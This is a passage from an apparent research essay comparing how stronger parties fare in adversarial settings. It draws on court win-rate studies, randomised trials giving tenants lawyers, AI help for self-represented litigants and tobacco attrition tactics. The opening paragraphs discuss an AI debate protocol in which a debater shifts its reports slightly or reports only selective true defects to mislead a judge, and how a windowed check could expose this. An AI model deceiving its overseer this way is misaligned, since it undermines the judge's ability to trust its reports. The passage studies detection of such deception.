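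It isn't clear how serious this channel is. With the same constants that led to 20 million ratings, the proof covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, and by a rough calculation, shifts that small would take millions of steps to reveal much. Holland and his colleagues also measure how much information the judge's record contains, whether or not the judge notices it. A judge who never detects the pattern wouldn't be misled by it, though someone who analysed the record later could be.

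Their partial remedy is to let the critic object to a pattern as well as a single step. The judge averages the debater's errors over a window of recent steps. Honest errors mostly cancel out, but deliberate shifts in one direction do not, so a window of 100 steps can expose shifts about a tenth the size of those a single-step check can expose. An honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while a debater that shifts its reports by more than the window allows wins less than 1 percent of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the check only catches inaccurate reports. A debater that described the bridge's defects accurately, but mentioned only those that suggested neglect, would presumably pass.

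## Whether court records show that stronger parties win more

Researchers can prove how well a debate rule protects the weaker side, but for courts they have to look at who has won. Most have studied appeals, because higher courts publish their decisions. In most of these records, governments win far more often than anyone else. Businesses have a small, inconsistent advantage over individuals, and in some courts they have none.

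### State supreme courts, 1870 to 1970

Wheeler and colleagues took a random sample of decisions from sixteen state supreme courts, covering every fifth year from 1870 to 1970. Law students read all 5,904 cases and recorded who the parties were and which side won. The decisions seldom mentioned anyone's wealth, so the researchers sorted the parties into five types and assumed that organisations were stronger than individuals, and large organisations stronger than small ones. They counted a government as stronger than a business of similar size because the government was more likely to be a repeat player.

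These courts upheld most of the decisions they reviewed, so a simple count of wins would have overstated the strength of parties that mostly defended appeals. City and state governments won 60 percent of the time, but they were defending in 71 percent of their cases. Wheeler and colleagues therefore used a measure that doesn't depend on how often a party appeals. They calculated each type of party's net advantage, which is its success rate when it appeals minus its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it.

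| Party type | Success rate when appealing | Opponents' success rate when appealing | Net advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and state governments | 48.2% | 36.4% | +11.8 |
| Business organisations | 41.6% | 38.5% | +3.1 |
| Individuals | 38.5% | 40.0% | −1.5 |
| Small-town governments | 42.5% | 44.1% | −1.6 |
| Small business proprietors | 39.8% | 45.2% | −5.4 |

This ranking only partly fits Galanter's thesis. Large governments came first, as he would expect, but individuals did better than small proprietors and about as well as small towns. In cases between parties of different types, the stronger side won 42.0 percent of its appeals and the weaker side 36.8 percent, an advantage of about 5 points that Wheeler and colleagues called "rather small". Between business organisations and individuals, the difference was only 1.8 points.

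The true gap may be larger, because the categories were crude. The researchers classified a motorist defended by an insurer as an individual, so the injured driver's case would have counted as one individual against another. Putting strong parties in the weak group, or the reverse, makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

The gap widened when the researchers looked at pairs with clearer roles. Landlords won 51 percent of their appeals against tenants, and tenants won 32 percent of theirs against landlords, but there were only 94 of these appeals in total. The net advantage was 12.2 points for employers in employment disputes and 9.4 points for creditors over debtors.

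These pairs are also where the law is most likely to favour one side. For example, a creditor with a signed contract often has the better case. Workplace accidents provide a rough test, because the law on them changed during the century. Employers had a net advantage of 12.7 points when injured workers had to sue for negligence, but only 2.4 points after workers' compensation systems replaced those rules. The employers presumably still had more money and experience than the workers, so much of their earlier advantage probably came from the rules.

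Wheeler and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the law or the judges favoured governments or businesses in general. Such a bias should have helped small towns and small firms too, but neither had a positive net advantage. The judges had also mostly come from small-town practice and had no obvious reason to prefer a state agency to a county sheriff. The researchers concluded that large organisations did better mainly because they were better at litigation.

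That argument works better for businesses than for governments, because large and small governments were often in court for different reasons. The researchers counted the state as the party in most criminal appeals, which may be hopeless more often than other appeals. Governments of all sizes had a net advantage of 11.6 points in criminal cases but only 5.4 points in civil ones. Even the civil figure could reflect careful choice of cases, since the data didn't include a measure of how strong each appeal was.

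Business's advantage also shrank over time, while government's grew. In disputes between private parties, the stronger side's advantage fell from about 6 points before 1935 to 1.8 points between 1940 and 1970. Over the same century, governments' win rate in civil cases rose from 49 to 67 percent. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that state and city governments had become more professional. The timing fits this explanation, since most of the increase came early in the twentieth century, when many of these governments were reforming.

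### Federal appeals and the politics of judges

The gaps are much wider in the US courts of appeals, which hear appeals from federal trial courts and agencies. Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* applied the same measure to a sample of published decisions from 1925 to 1988. The federal government had a net advantage of 25.6 points, and state and local governments had 15.6. Businesses had −2.8 and individuals had −12.6.

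Businesses score below zero partly because they often face the federal government. In cases against individuals, they had a net advantage of 6.3 points, compared with 34.5 points for the federal government. The business figure varied widely over time. It was 33.6 points between 1937 and 1945, but individuals had a 6.4-point advantage in the 1960s. The federal government was ahead of both individuals and businesses in every period.

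Hopeless criminal appeals explain only part of the federal government's advantage over individuals, which was 43.2 points in criminal cases but still 26.7 points in civil cases. The courts of appeals must hear every appeal within their jurisdiction, so their choice of cases can't explain the advantage.

Songer and colleagues also tested whether judges' politics explained the outcomes. Three judges usually decide a federal appeal, and the researchers recorded whether Democratic or Republican presidents had appointed the majority. They also classed the decision under appeal as liberal or conservative. Panels with a Democratic majority should be more likely to overturn conservative decisions, and those with a Republican majority more likely to overturn liberal ones.

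The odds that an appeal would succeed were 61 percent higher when the panel's politics favoured overturning the decision. But the type of party still mattered after the researchers controlled for this. They ranked parties on four levels: individuals, businesses, state or local governments, and the federal government. Each level up raised an appellant's odds of winning by 39 percent. If an individual had a 26 percent chance of winning, a business in the same position would have a chance of about 33 percent, and the federal government about 49 percent.

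So party politics does not explain why stronger litigants win. A preference shared by judges of both parties might explain it, but comparing judges by the appointing president's party wouldn't reveal that preference. For example, judges of either party may trust a federal prosecutor more than a convicted defendant. The law also requires judges to give considerable weight to the views of federal agencies, which helps the government in many civil cases regardless of its lawyers or budget.

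The four-step ranking provides little evidence about whether businesses on their own have an advantage. The calculation treats the step from individual to business as helping as much as the step from business to government, so it could show a benefit for every step even if only governments had an advantage.

Songer and colleagues thought their results suggested that experience mattered more than money. A rich party can spend money whether it is appealing or defending, but only the side that lost can decide whether to appeal. If the advantage comes from skill in choosing cases, a party's type should matter more when it appeals, and it did. Each step up the ranking raised an appellant's odds by 39 percent, but a step up by the defending party lowered those odds by only 10 percent. A sceptic could take this as evidence of the selection effect, though Galanter counted the choice of cases among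 a repeat player's advantages.

The researchers also checked how many parties were repeat players. None of 30 individuals whose cases the courts decided in 1988 had appeared there in the previous five years, while 24 of 50 businesses had. About half the businesses were newcomers to these courts, which may help explain why businesses as a group did little better than individuals.

### Courts where the usual order fails

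Songer and colleagues compared their results with earlier research on other courts. The table gives the net advantage of each type of party, in percentage points. The government column shows the federal government where there is one, city and state governments for the state courts, and all levels of government for the Philippines.

| Court | Government | Businesses | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
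| US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | +11.8 | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| US courts of appeals, 1925–1988 | +25.6 | −2.8 | −12.6 |
| US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 | −11.9 | −17.4 |
| Supreme Court of Canada, 1949–1992 | +20.4 | −5.9 | −9.6 |
| Philippine Supreme Court, 1961–1986 | −10.8 | −9.1 | +13.7 |

The business column leaves out the largest companies in Canada and in the US Supreme Court, because the researchers there counted them separately. These companies had a net advantage of 15 points in Canada but −19.3 in the US Supreme Court, which was worse than the figure for individuals. Large companies have money and good lawyers in both countries, so those resources can't be enough to produce a winning record at the highest level.

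In the US Supreme Court, success depended heavily on which judges were sitting. Poor people did better when the court was liberal, and businesses did best when it was conservative. Poor individuals even had a net advantage over state governments. The Supreme Court mostly takes cases where the law allows more than one answer, which is probably why judges' politics matter more there than in lower courts.

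In the Philippine court, the usual order is completely reversed, and weaker parties win more often. Stacia Haynie, who studied the court, suggested that judges in a developing country may side with weaker parties to win public support for the court. If she is right, judges can more than cancel out the advantages of money and experience. But win rates can't confirm her guess about judges' motives, because individuals there may have brought stronger cases.

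### How much lawyers explain

Many of the advantages on Galanter's list depend on having a good lawyer. Wheeler and colleagues could measure lawyer quality only roughly, by whether a party's lawyer worked alone or in a firm. In private disputes, the weaker side won 43.9 percent of its appeals when it had a firm and its opponent had a lawyer working alone. When the positions were reversed, it won 30.9 percent.

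Differences in representation did not account for the whole advantage. When both sides had firms, stronger parties were still 5.4 points ahead, and when both had lawyers working alone, they were 6.2 points ahead. A firm also seemed to help the weaker side little when the gap in strength was very large, but only 18 appeals fell into that group, too few to be sure.

Szmer and colleagues measured lawyers more carefully in federal appeals from 1997 to 2002. Their measure combined the lawyer's experience with earlier appeals, whether the lawyer had attended one of fifteen leading law schools, and the size of the legal team. Stronger parties hired better teams by this measure. The federal government's lead came mainly from experience. Large corporations drew 30 percent of their lawyers from the leading schools, compared with the government's 24 percent.

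They then looked at how individual judges voted, comparing appellants whose lawyers were much better than their opponents' with appellants whose lawyers were much worse (one standard deviation above and below the average difference). Appellants with the better lawyers were 8 percentage points more likely to win a judge's vote. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for what type of party each side was, so about half of the apparent effect of lawyers seems to have come from the kind of client who hires them.

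Even with lawyers of the same measured quality, a typical appellant had a 45 percent chance of winning a judge's vote against a small business, but a 34 percent chance against the federal government. The measure of lawyer quality can't capture everything a client pays for, since a company may buy three times as many hours from the same lawyer. Good lawyers may also turn down weak appeals, so even the remaining 4 points might reflect the cases they accept. Experiments that assign free legal help by lottery avoid that problem.

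When Szmer and colleagues removed every case involving the federal government, stronger types of party no longer had an advantage in bringing appeals, though they still had one in defending against them. Better lawyers still raised an appellant's chance of winning by 8 percentage points. In a separate calculation that treated each type of party as its own category instead of ranking them, large corporations did no better as appellants than individuals did, and if anything, they did worse.

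Szmer and colleagues concluded that strong parties other than the federal government don't win by picking better appeals. That seems right for the appeals they bring, but they can also improve their record when defending a trial win. A company that won at trial on weak grounds can settle before the higher court rules, much as the firm with 100 claims settled its strongest opponents' cases. Defenders' remaining advantage could therefore come from settlements, from resources the researchers didn't measure, or both.

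### Why governments win so often

According to Szmer and colleagues, the federal government had a much larger advantage when it appealed than when it defended against an appeal. A judge was 36 percentage points more likely to vote for an appeal by the government than for a similar appeal in a case without the government. When the other side appealed, a judge was only 7 points less likely to vote for the appeal than in a similar case without the government. Controlling for the quality of lawyers hardly changed either figure, so better lawyers are not the main reason the government wins.

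A more likely reason is that the government chooses its appeals carefully. It was appealing in only 6 percent of the votes in the data and defending in 47 percent. Szmer and colleagues interviewed more than 60 federal appeals judges between 2004 and 2014, and most of them mentioned this selectivity. One said that the government appeals a social security award only when it thinks the award was outrageous. Another thought this screening probably mattered more than the quality of argument, because public defenders often argue well too.

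Selection can't easily account for all of the government's success, and the judges had other explanations. Some said they trusted government lawyers more because these lawyers would point out the arguments on both sides. This resembles the advantage Galanter expected repeat players to gain from their reputations, since a lawyer who regularly appears before the same judge needs to keep that judge's trust. Others pointed to the law, and one said that Congress writes laws to favour the national government, including the rules on the burden of proof and the standards that judges apply on appeal.

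None of the judges thought their own political views explained why repeat players do well. That isn't very strong evidence, because judges may not notice that influence or want to admit it. Their accounts of screening are more useful, since they fit the large difference between the government's results when it appeals and when it defends.

Chen, Huang and Lin (2014), in *Party Capability versus Court Preference*, studied 2,396 civil appeals that Taiwan's Supreme Court decided in 2008 and 2009. The court can dismiss an appeal without considering who is right, and did so in 61 percent of these cases. Because it publishes almost all of its dismissals, the researchers could separate the court's decision whether to hear an appeal from its decision about who wins. Most studies have to treat these as one decision.

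Stronger parties again did better overall. The central government had a net advantage of 14.6 points and local governments 11.0, compared with 0.6 for businesses and −1.6 for individuals. But nearly all of the advantage came from the court's first decision, whether to hear the appeal. Stronger parties were more likely to get a hearing, even after the researchers controlled for the number and experience of their lawyers. Once the court had agreed to hear an appeal, neither the type of party nor its lawyers had a significant effect on who won.

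The gap was largest for the central government, with the court hearing 59 percent of its appeals but only 31 percent of the appeals against it. For businesses and individuals, the two rates differed by less than 2 percentage points. In cases between a business and an individual, the researchers found no significant difference in who got a hearing after controlling for the appellant's lawyers. An appellant with three or more lawyers was about 18 percentage points more likely to be heard than one with a single lawyer.

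Chen and colleagues argue that the court favours the central government. Taiwan has no equivalent of the US Solicitor General to decide which cases are worth appealing, and each agency hires its own lawyers. The central government won 60 percent of its appeals that the court agreed to hear, compared with 68 percent for individuals and 73 percent for businesses. Its share should have been higher if its agencies were choosing only strong appeals. The researchers suggest that judges who have spent their careers as public servants see themselves as part of the government. A preference for the government would be easier to hide in a dismissal, which needs almost no explanation, than in a full judgment.

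This argument rests on very few cases. The central government brought only 51 appeals. The court heard 30 of them, and the government won 18. With three more wins, it would have done slightly better than individuals. The low rate of hearings for appeals against the government is based on 145 cases and is more convincing, because the court decides whether to hear an appeal mainly from the appellant's brief, so the name of the other party should make no difference. But people who lose to the government may also have weaker grounds for appeal, and the researchers had no measure of that.

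A government may win because it appeals selectively, because judges trust its lawyers, because the law favours it, or because a court prefers to hear its side. A company can match only the first two of these advantages. Studies that group governments with businesses as "stronger parties" therefore make Galanter's thesis look better supported for private parties than it is.

### Trial courts

Appeals are an imperfect test of Galanter's thesis, which was mostly about trial courts. Parties who run out of money or never find a lawyer rarely reach an appeal, and Wheeler and colleagues acknowledged that few truly weak parties reach a state supreme court. Songer and colleagues cite several older studies of trial courts in which governments won more often than businesses, and organisations more often than individuals. But these studies, like most of the research on appeals, inferred a party's resources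 from its type.

Khan (2015), in *'To Have and Have Not'*, avoided that substitute by using historical records that showed the wealth and occupation of litigants in civil district courts, and how many lawsuits each of them filed over a long period. The repeat players tended to be richer and to work in occupations where a reputation for being hard to deal with in court was probably useful. But wealth had no effect on who won, which depended more on the type of case.

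This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the rich win because they are rich. It also suggests that rich people could win more often without having any advantage over a poorer person with the same claim, if they mostly bring simple debt claims, which usually succeed. These courts mainly enforced debts, though, and wealth can do little to change the outcome when a debt is clear. It might matter more in cases that depend on disputed evidence or expensive experts.

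Many modern lawsuits depend on experts. Since 1993, federal trial judges have had to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. If the judge excludes the injured driver's medical expert, the driver could lose most of the claim before the trial starts. A party with more money can hire more credible experts and challenge the other side's experts more thoroughly.

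A 2026 analysis of 811 of these rulings found that parties with more resources and experience were, on average, better at excluding their opponents' experts and keeping their own. But results differed sharply between judges, with stronger parties doing better before the most conservative judges and weaker parties doing better before the most liberal ones.

If the advantage came only from hiring better experts, it should not reverse when the judge changes. The studies of federal appeals may have missed a similar pattern, because they estimated stronger parties' advantage after controlling for judges' politics but did not test whether it varied between judges. Case selection could also contribute to the difference. A company can settle early if it draws a liberal judge and fight on if it draws a conservative one, so the two kinds of judge may be ruling on quite different disputes.

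## Whether giving the weaker side a lawyer changes the result

Court records can't easily show what a lawyer adds, because people with lawyers may have different cases from people without them. Suppose 200 tenants face eviction and half of them have a good defence. Sixty percent of those with a good defence keep their homes, and 20 percent of the others do, whether or not they have a lawyer. If lawyers take on 80 of the tenants with good defences and 20 of the others, 52 percent of the represented tenants will keep their homes, compared with 28 percent of the rest, even though the lawyers made no difference to the outcomes.

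If a coin toss decides who gets a lawyer, each group will include about 50 tenants with a good defence, and about 40 percent of each group will keep their homes. The comparison then correctly shows that the lawyers made no difference. A coin toss also balances things nobody can measure, such as how patient each landlord is. So if the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the lawyers must be the reason.

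Researchers can run a lottery like this when a legal aid office has more applicants than lawyers. Most have studied evictions, where the two sides are very unequal. In Los Angeles in 2023, nearly 92 percent of landlords and about 14 percent of tenants had lawyers, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026).

### The New York experiment

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reported the first such experiment, which took place in Manhattan's Housing Court in 1993 and 1994. A paralegal approached tenants waiting in line to respond to a landlord's claim for unpaid rent. Tenants qualified if they had no lawyer, an income low enough for legal aid and a case that could end in eviction, and if a legal aid lawyer thought representation would help. The lawyer then opened a numbered envelope that determined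 whether the tenant was offered a lawyer or went back to the line, with 134 tenants in each group. The same three judges heard both groups' cases without knowing who was in the study.

Only 56 percent of the tenants in the first group got a lawyer, mainly because the project had first planned to give some of them just advice or a paralegal's help. In the other group, 4 percent found a lawyer on their own. The safest comparison is between the two full groups, because the tenants who ended up with lawyers may have differed from those who didn't. Courts entered judgments against 32 percent of the first group and 52 percent of the second. In the first group, 16 percent defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 28 percent in the second. The first group also had fewer eviction orders and more agreements that required the landlord to make repairs or reduce the rent.

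In the study's best-known figures, 22 percent of represented tenants had judgments against them, compared with 51 percent of unrepresented tenants. These figures may compare everyone who had a lawyer with everyone who did not, but the lottery randomised only the offer of a lawyer. The offer raised the share of tenants with lawyers by 52 percentage points and cut judgments by 20 points. If it worked only by providing lawyers, having a lawyer reduced a tenant's chance of losing by about 38 points, rather than the 29 points between the best-known figures. Cassidy and Currie (2022), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, summarise the experiment as showing that represented tenants were about half as likely to be evicted. But the court records showed only eviction orders, not whether anyone had to move out.

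Cases took 111 days on average when the project offered a lawyer, compared with 82 when it did not. Cases with the offer did not require significantly more motions overall, and tenants or landlords filed motions after judgment in 13 percent of them, compared with 29 percent of cases without it. Such motions are typically requests to extend the time to pay or to undo an agreement that was too harsh.

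Seron and colleagues describe the benefits as independent of the merits. This means the two groups had equally strong cases on average, not that a lawyer could win any case. The lawyers may have changed the outcome only for tenants who had a defence.

Most of the lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms who handled one or two of these cases each, so they were not repeat players in Housing Court. But experienced legal aid staff worked closely with them on every case. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tenants benefited from having any lawyer or from having one with access to that experience.

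### When the comparison group also gets help

Two later trials in Massachusetts had different results. In both, a legal aid office offered some tenants full representation by a staff lawyer, and the rest could get more limited help. In the trial reported in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013), about two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. In the trial reported in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), the offer had no statistically significant benefit. Greiner and colleagues later compared the two trials, which differed in several ways.

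| | District Court trial | Housing Court trial |
|---|---|---|
| How tenants entered | The office sought them out early and screened them | Tenants came to the office, which did not screen them |
| Help for the comparison group | Help from a staff lawyer with the written answer and discovery requests | The same help, plus referral to a lawyer for the day of the hearing |
| Lawyers' style | Aggressive and confrontational | Focused on reaching a deal |
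| Kept their homes | About two thirds with the offer, one third without | No significant difference |

The Housing Court trial compared having a lawyer for the whole case with having one for only its most important day. Its result may mean that lawyers don't help, or that one day of help is nearly as good as full representation. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, suggests that the one-day programme may have been especially strong. It also points out that the court's housing specialists ran forceful mediation sessions and the judge encouraged settlement, which may have left the lawyers little room to change the result.

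In the District Court trial, by contrast, full representation made a large difference even though nearly everyone in the comparison group had received some help from a lawyer. The lawyers' aggressive style may be the reason, or the office may have chosen tenants whom a lawyer could help. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Each also had fewer than 200 cases, so the Housing Court trial could easily have missed a real benefit of ten percentage points.

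### New York's right to counsel

Small trials also can't show what happens when a whole city offers free lawyers. New York passed a law in 2017 to provide them to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. The city started with ten zip codes that already had a similar programme and added five more each year. Cassidy and Currie used this gradual roll-out in place of a lottery. They compared eviction cases in the same zip code before and after the programme began, and used zip codes still without it to account for other changes over the same months. Their data covered about 728,000 cases filed between January 2016 and June 2019.

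When the programme reached a zip code, the share of tenants with lawyers rose by 12.4 percentage points, and the share of cases in which the landlord won possession of the home fell by 4.0 points. If the programme affected results only by providing lawyers, it reduced the landlord's chance of winning possession by about 32 points for tenants who gained a lawyer through it (4.0 divided by 0.124). The table gives this effect for three outcomes, with 95 percent ranges based on the published standard errors. The last column compares cases from the same home, using only addresses with more than one case.

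| Outcome | Reduction, all cases | Reduction, same home compared |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord wins possession | 32 points (24 to 40) | 33 points (23 to 44) |
| Court issues an eviction warrant | 32 points (25 to 40) | 34 points (23 to 45) |
| Marshals carry out an eviction | 8 points (4 to 13) | 6 points (−1 to 13) |

Money judgments also fell by an average of $877 for tenants who gained a lawyer. The average judgment in comparable cases in 2016 was $1,277.

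The effect on completed evictions is smaller and less certain than the others, partly because these evictions are much rarer. Marshals carry out only about a quarter of warrants, since many tenants pay what they owe or move out first. Court records may have missed some tenants who had lawyers. In the worst case that Cassidy and Currie consider, correcting for this would roughly halve all of the effects.

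The method assumes that landlords did not start bringing different kinds of cases once tenants had lawyers. Cassidy and Currie checked dozens of characteristics, including the rent claimed and the type of building, and found almost no change. Their data also show why simply comparing tenants with and without lawyers can be misleading. Tenants with lawyers had larger money judgments against them than otherwise similar tenants without lawyers, probably because people in worse trouble were more likely to get a lawyer.

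Lawyers seem to have changed results mostly outside the courtroom. Tenants without lawyers often settle after a hurried talk with the landlord's lawyer in a corridor, and a judge then turns the agreement into a judgment. Legal representation reduced the chance of such a judgment by 23 percentage points, and the chance of losing by missing a later court date by 8 points. It had no significant effect on the share of cases that ended in a judgment after a hearing or trial. The programme did not help tenants who never responded to the landlord's claim, because tenants usually met the lawyers at their first court appearance.

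### Correcting errors or buying time

A lawyer can change the result without making it more accurate. If a landlord claims too much rent, or the tenant has a right to pay less because the heating failed, a lawyer can prevent a mistake. If the tenant owes the full amount and can't pay it, the lawyer may only be able to delay the eviction. In New York, having a lawyer delayed judgment by an average of 85 days. At $1,200 a month, that is about $3,400 in rent that the landlord may never recover, but the extra time may be very valuable to a family looking for another home.

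Some critics doubt that more lawyers make results fairer. In an earlier draft, Cassidy and Currie cite a Supreme Court warning that giving one side a lawyer could make a case "less fair overall", for instance by delaying payment to someone who deserves it. They also discuss the argument that when both sides have lawyers, the result may be the same as if neither did, but both have spent more. This argument is weak for evictions because nearly all landlords already have lawyers, so a tenant without one would usually face a landlord who has one.

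Some evidence suggests that lawyers correct errors. The legal aid staff in the 1993 experiment said that lawyers worked out how much rent tenants really owed, obtained rent reductions for repairs that landlords had not made, and dealt with a welfare agency that had sometimes sent the rent to the wrong landlord. In the Detroit court, many tenants apparently had valid defences that they never raised. Cassidy and Currie followed New York homes for 15 months after a case began. Landlords did not file more new cases against tenants in the programme's zip codes, and the benefits to tenants were about as large as before. If lawyers had only added 85 days, most of the benefit should have disappeared by the end of those 15 months.

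The best evidence for delay comes from Memphis, where tenants have less legal protection than in New York. In *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, Caspi and Rafkin (2024) randomly offered 307 tenants a free lawyer and compared them with 833 others, who got only a little information about their rights. Within 180 days, courts had ordered the eviction of 61 percent of the comparison group. Having a lawyer reduced that risk by 22.5 percentage points (standard error 4.9) and roughly halved the average amount courts ordered tenants to pay.

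For the first ten months of the trial, lawyers could help tenants apply to a $100 million pandemic fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed, lawyers still prevented many judgments in the first 30 days, but most of the effect had gone by day 180. The remaining reduction was 8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 22-point reduction to a 6-point increase. The trial did not randomise access to the fund, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the weaker effect. But while the fund was open, controlling for whether tenants received rent aid also removed about two thirds of the lawyers' effect.

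In Memphis, lawyers changed results mostly by finding money to pay landlords. The landlords got their rent, so this was not much of a victory over them, and it did not correct a legal error in the usual sense. New York's strict housing rules may give lawyers more real defences. Tenants in Memphis still valued lawyers highly after the fund closed, and 42 percent of those surveyed preferred one to $1,000 in cash. Most said a lawyer would reduce their stress, while only 39 percent mentioned fighting the eviction in court.

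Delay can help a tenant, who stays in the home while the case continues, but someone waiting for unemployment benefits has to go without the money. Cassidy and Currie describe a randomised trial by Greiner and Pattanayak of legal help for people denied these benefits. It found no effect on their chance of success, and their cases took longer.

Delays and lost rent may also affect people who never go to court. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that New York's programme raised advertised rents by $22 to $38 a month within two years. The increase doesn't show that the extra wins were undeserved, since making landlords carry out overdue repairs would also raise their costs. Researchers could settle this by asking housing experts to read a sample of case files and decide who should have won, as Studdert and Mello did for malpractice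 claims. None of these eviction studies did that, so they show that representation affects who wins, but not how often the new winner should have won.

### AI help for people without lawyers

AI systems could offer legal help to far more people than legal aid offices can, and many people already seem to use them to write their own complaints. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that the number of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, rose 62 percent between 2019 and 2025, while other cases fell 3 percent. The increase was largest in the kinds of suit where most of the work is drafting.

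Self-represented people have filed more cases since AI tools became common, but they have not won many more. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that their cases took about as long as before. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Shah and Levy's data show that judges dismissed about 60 percent of these cases before AI tools became common and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and self-represented people still won fewer than 1 percent of cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* describes the settlement figures as showing signs of a small improvement. It also argues that household debt and weaker federal enforcement may explain part of the rise in filings.

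Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with other recent complaints by people without lawyers. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the AI-style complaints and 53.6 percent of the others, even though the AI-style complaints cited more legal authorities. People may use AI to bring claims that no lawyer would accept, or that they would never have filed on their own, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made the cases worse. Because people weren't randomly assigned to use AI, we can't tell how the same people would have done without it.

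No randomised trial seems to have reported yet on whether AI legal help changes who wins. Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles court plan to test an AI tool that helps court staff find legal errors before the court enters a default judgment against a tenant. This test could be especially informative because it would look directly at whether landlords were entitled to the judgments they requested. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) describes a separate registered trial of help for tenants in the same court. That trial is due to run until the end of 2027 and will count how many tenants respond to the landlord's claim and how many lose by default.

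An earlier kind of online help gives some reason for caution. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) describes an Arizona website that explained possible defences and filled in court forms. It had no overall effect on attendance or results, and Hispanic tenants who received the link were more likely to be ordered to leave. The researchers suggest that some tenants did enough to provoke their landlords but not enough to win. This is a guess, and the subgroup difference may be chance. The coalition also campaigns for a right to a lawyer, so it has a reason to emphasise the failures of cheaper help. An AI system that can answer a tenant's questions might work better than the website, but it still couldn't negotiate with the landlord's lawyer in the corridor.

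### Large commercial disputes

None of these trials involved a dispute between two companies. Most compared having a lawyer with having none, in simplified proceedings that usually end within months. New York's programme cost about $3,200 per household, and a lawyer in Memphis cost $250 to $325 per case. Even a typical car-injury suit costs each side about $43,000 if it goes through trial and appeal.

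In a large commercial dispute, both sides usually have experienced lawyers, though one may have many more. A tenant's first lawyer can stop the tenant from missing a deadline or signing a bad agreement, but a company's fiftieth lawyer probably adds much less, unless the extra work forces the other side to spend money it doesn't have. The eviction trials can't test that possibility, because the legal aid office paid for the tenant's lawyer and neither side faced a long fight over discovery.

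The Massachusetts trials come closest to comparing more legal help with less. One found a large benefit from the extra help and the other found no clear benefit, so they give little basis for predicting what happens when a company with five lawyers faces one with fifty. It would be hard to test this by assigning lawyers by lottery, since large companies choose and pay for their own.

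## How often cost, not argument, ends a case

The evidence on attrition in large disputes comes from individual cases and from surveys of what lawyers spent, because the size of a company's legal team isn't assigned at random. The best-documented case is the American tobacco industry's defence against smokers' lawsuits. Lawyers on both sides recorded what the litigation cost, and a lawyer for one of the companies explained in writing how the industry won.

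### Eight lawsuits against cigarette makers

In 1983 three New Jersey law firms agreed to sue cigarette companies together on behalf of smokers with lung cancer. They filed eight cases, all on contingency, and paid the expenses themselves. Nearly ten years later one of the firms, Budd Larner, asked a federal court for permission to drop one of these clients, Susan Haines, who was suing over the death of Peter Rossi, a smoker. According to the firm's accounts in the judge's opinion, Lechner (1993), *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc*, the three firms had spent about $1.2 million on expenses and well over $5 million worth of lawyers' and paralegals' time. Of the eight cases, Budd Larner was still handling only Haines's and possibly one other.

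The firm said it had signed thousands of contingency agreements and had rarely, if ever, asked to leave a case because of the cost. It expected Haines's case to cost about as much as Cipollone, another of the eight, which it had taken to trial. From the stage Haines had reached until the verdict, Cipollone took more than $500,000 in expenses and about $2 million in working time. The appeals took another $150,000 in expenses and $900,000 in time. The jury awarded $400,000, less than the expenses alone, and an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Budd Larner's problem was worse than that of the supplier in the earlier example, which had a worthwhile claim but too little cash to pursue it, because the firm would probably lose money even if Haines won.

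Much of the cost came from questioning witnesses. Stern (1993), in *Smith v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co*, an appeals court opinion in another of the eight cases, reports the plaintiffs' firms' count of the days spent. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent 80 days questioning fact witnesses and 27 questioning experts, while the companies' lawyers spent 222 and 70. The plaintiffs' firms needed another day and a half to prepare for each of these days, which brought their total to about a thousand working days. They also had to read 600,000 documents from one company, R.J. Reynolds, and the parties filed more than 100 motions in Cipollone alone.

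The tobacco companies refused to settle with any smoker. Guardino and Daynard, in *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct*, quote a 1980 report in which a lawyer for Reynolds explained why. He wrote that if the industry lost or settled even one case, thousands of other people might claim, and paying them all would be ruinous however small the payments. A repeat player has to consider the later claims that a settlement might attract. Suppose a company could fight a claim for $5 million or settle it for $400,000. If settling would bring in twelve more claims of the same size, fighting is cheaper, because settling all thirteen would cost $5.2 million.

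In April 1988 another Reynolds lawyer, J. Michael Jordan, wrote to colleagues about nine California suits that the plaintiffs had dropped. He said the company's aggressive discovery had made such cases extremely expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers, particularly those who worked alone. He added, borrowing from General Patton, that the company had won by making its opponent spend all his money, not by spending all its own.

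Lawyers rarely admit to this in writing, so the memo is strong evidence of what Reynolds was trying to do, but it is weaker evidence that cost alone ended the nine cases. Jordan was reporting a success to colleagues and had some reason to credit the company's tactics. The plaintiffs' lawyers may also have expected to lose. A Philip Morris lawyer boasted in 1993 that his company had not lost a smoking case in almost 40 years, and many jurors thought that people who chose to smoke had only themselves to blame. Guardino and Daynard attribute the dropped cases to the industry's wealth, but they are campaigners against tobacco and don't try to estimate how many of the plaintiffs would have won.

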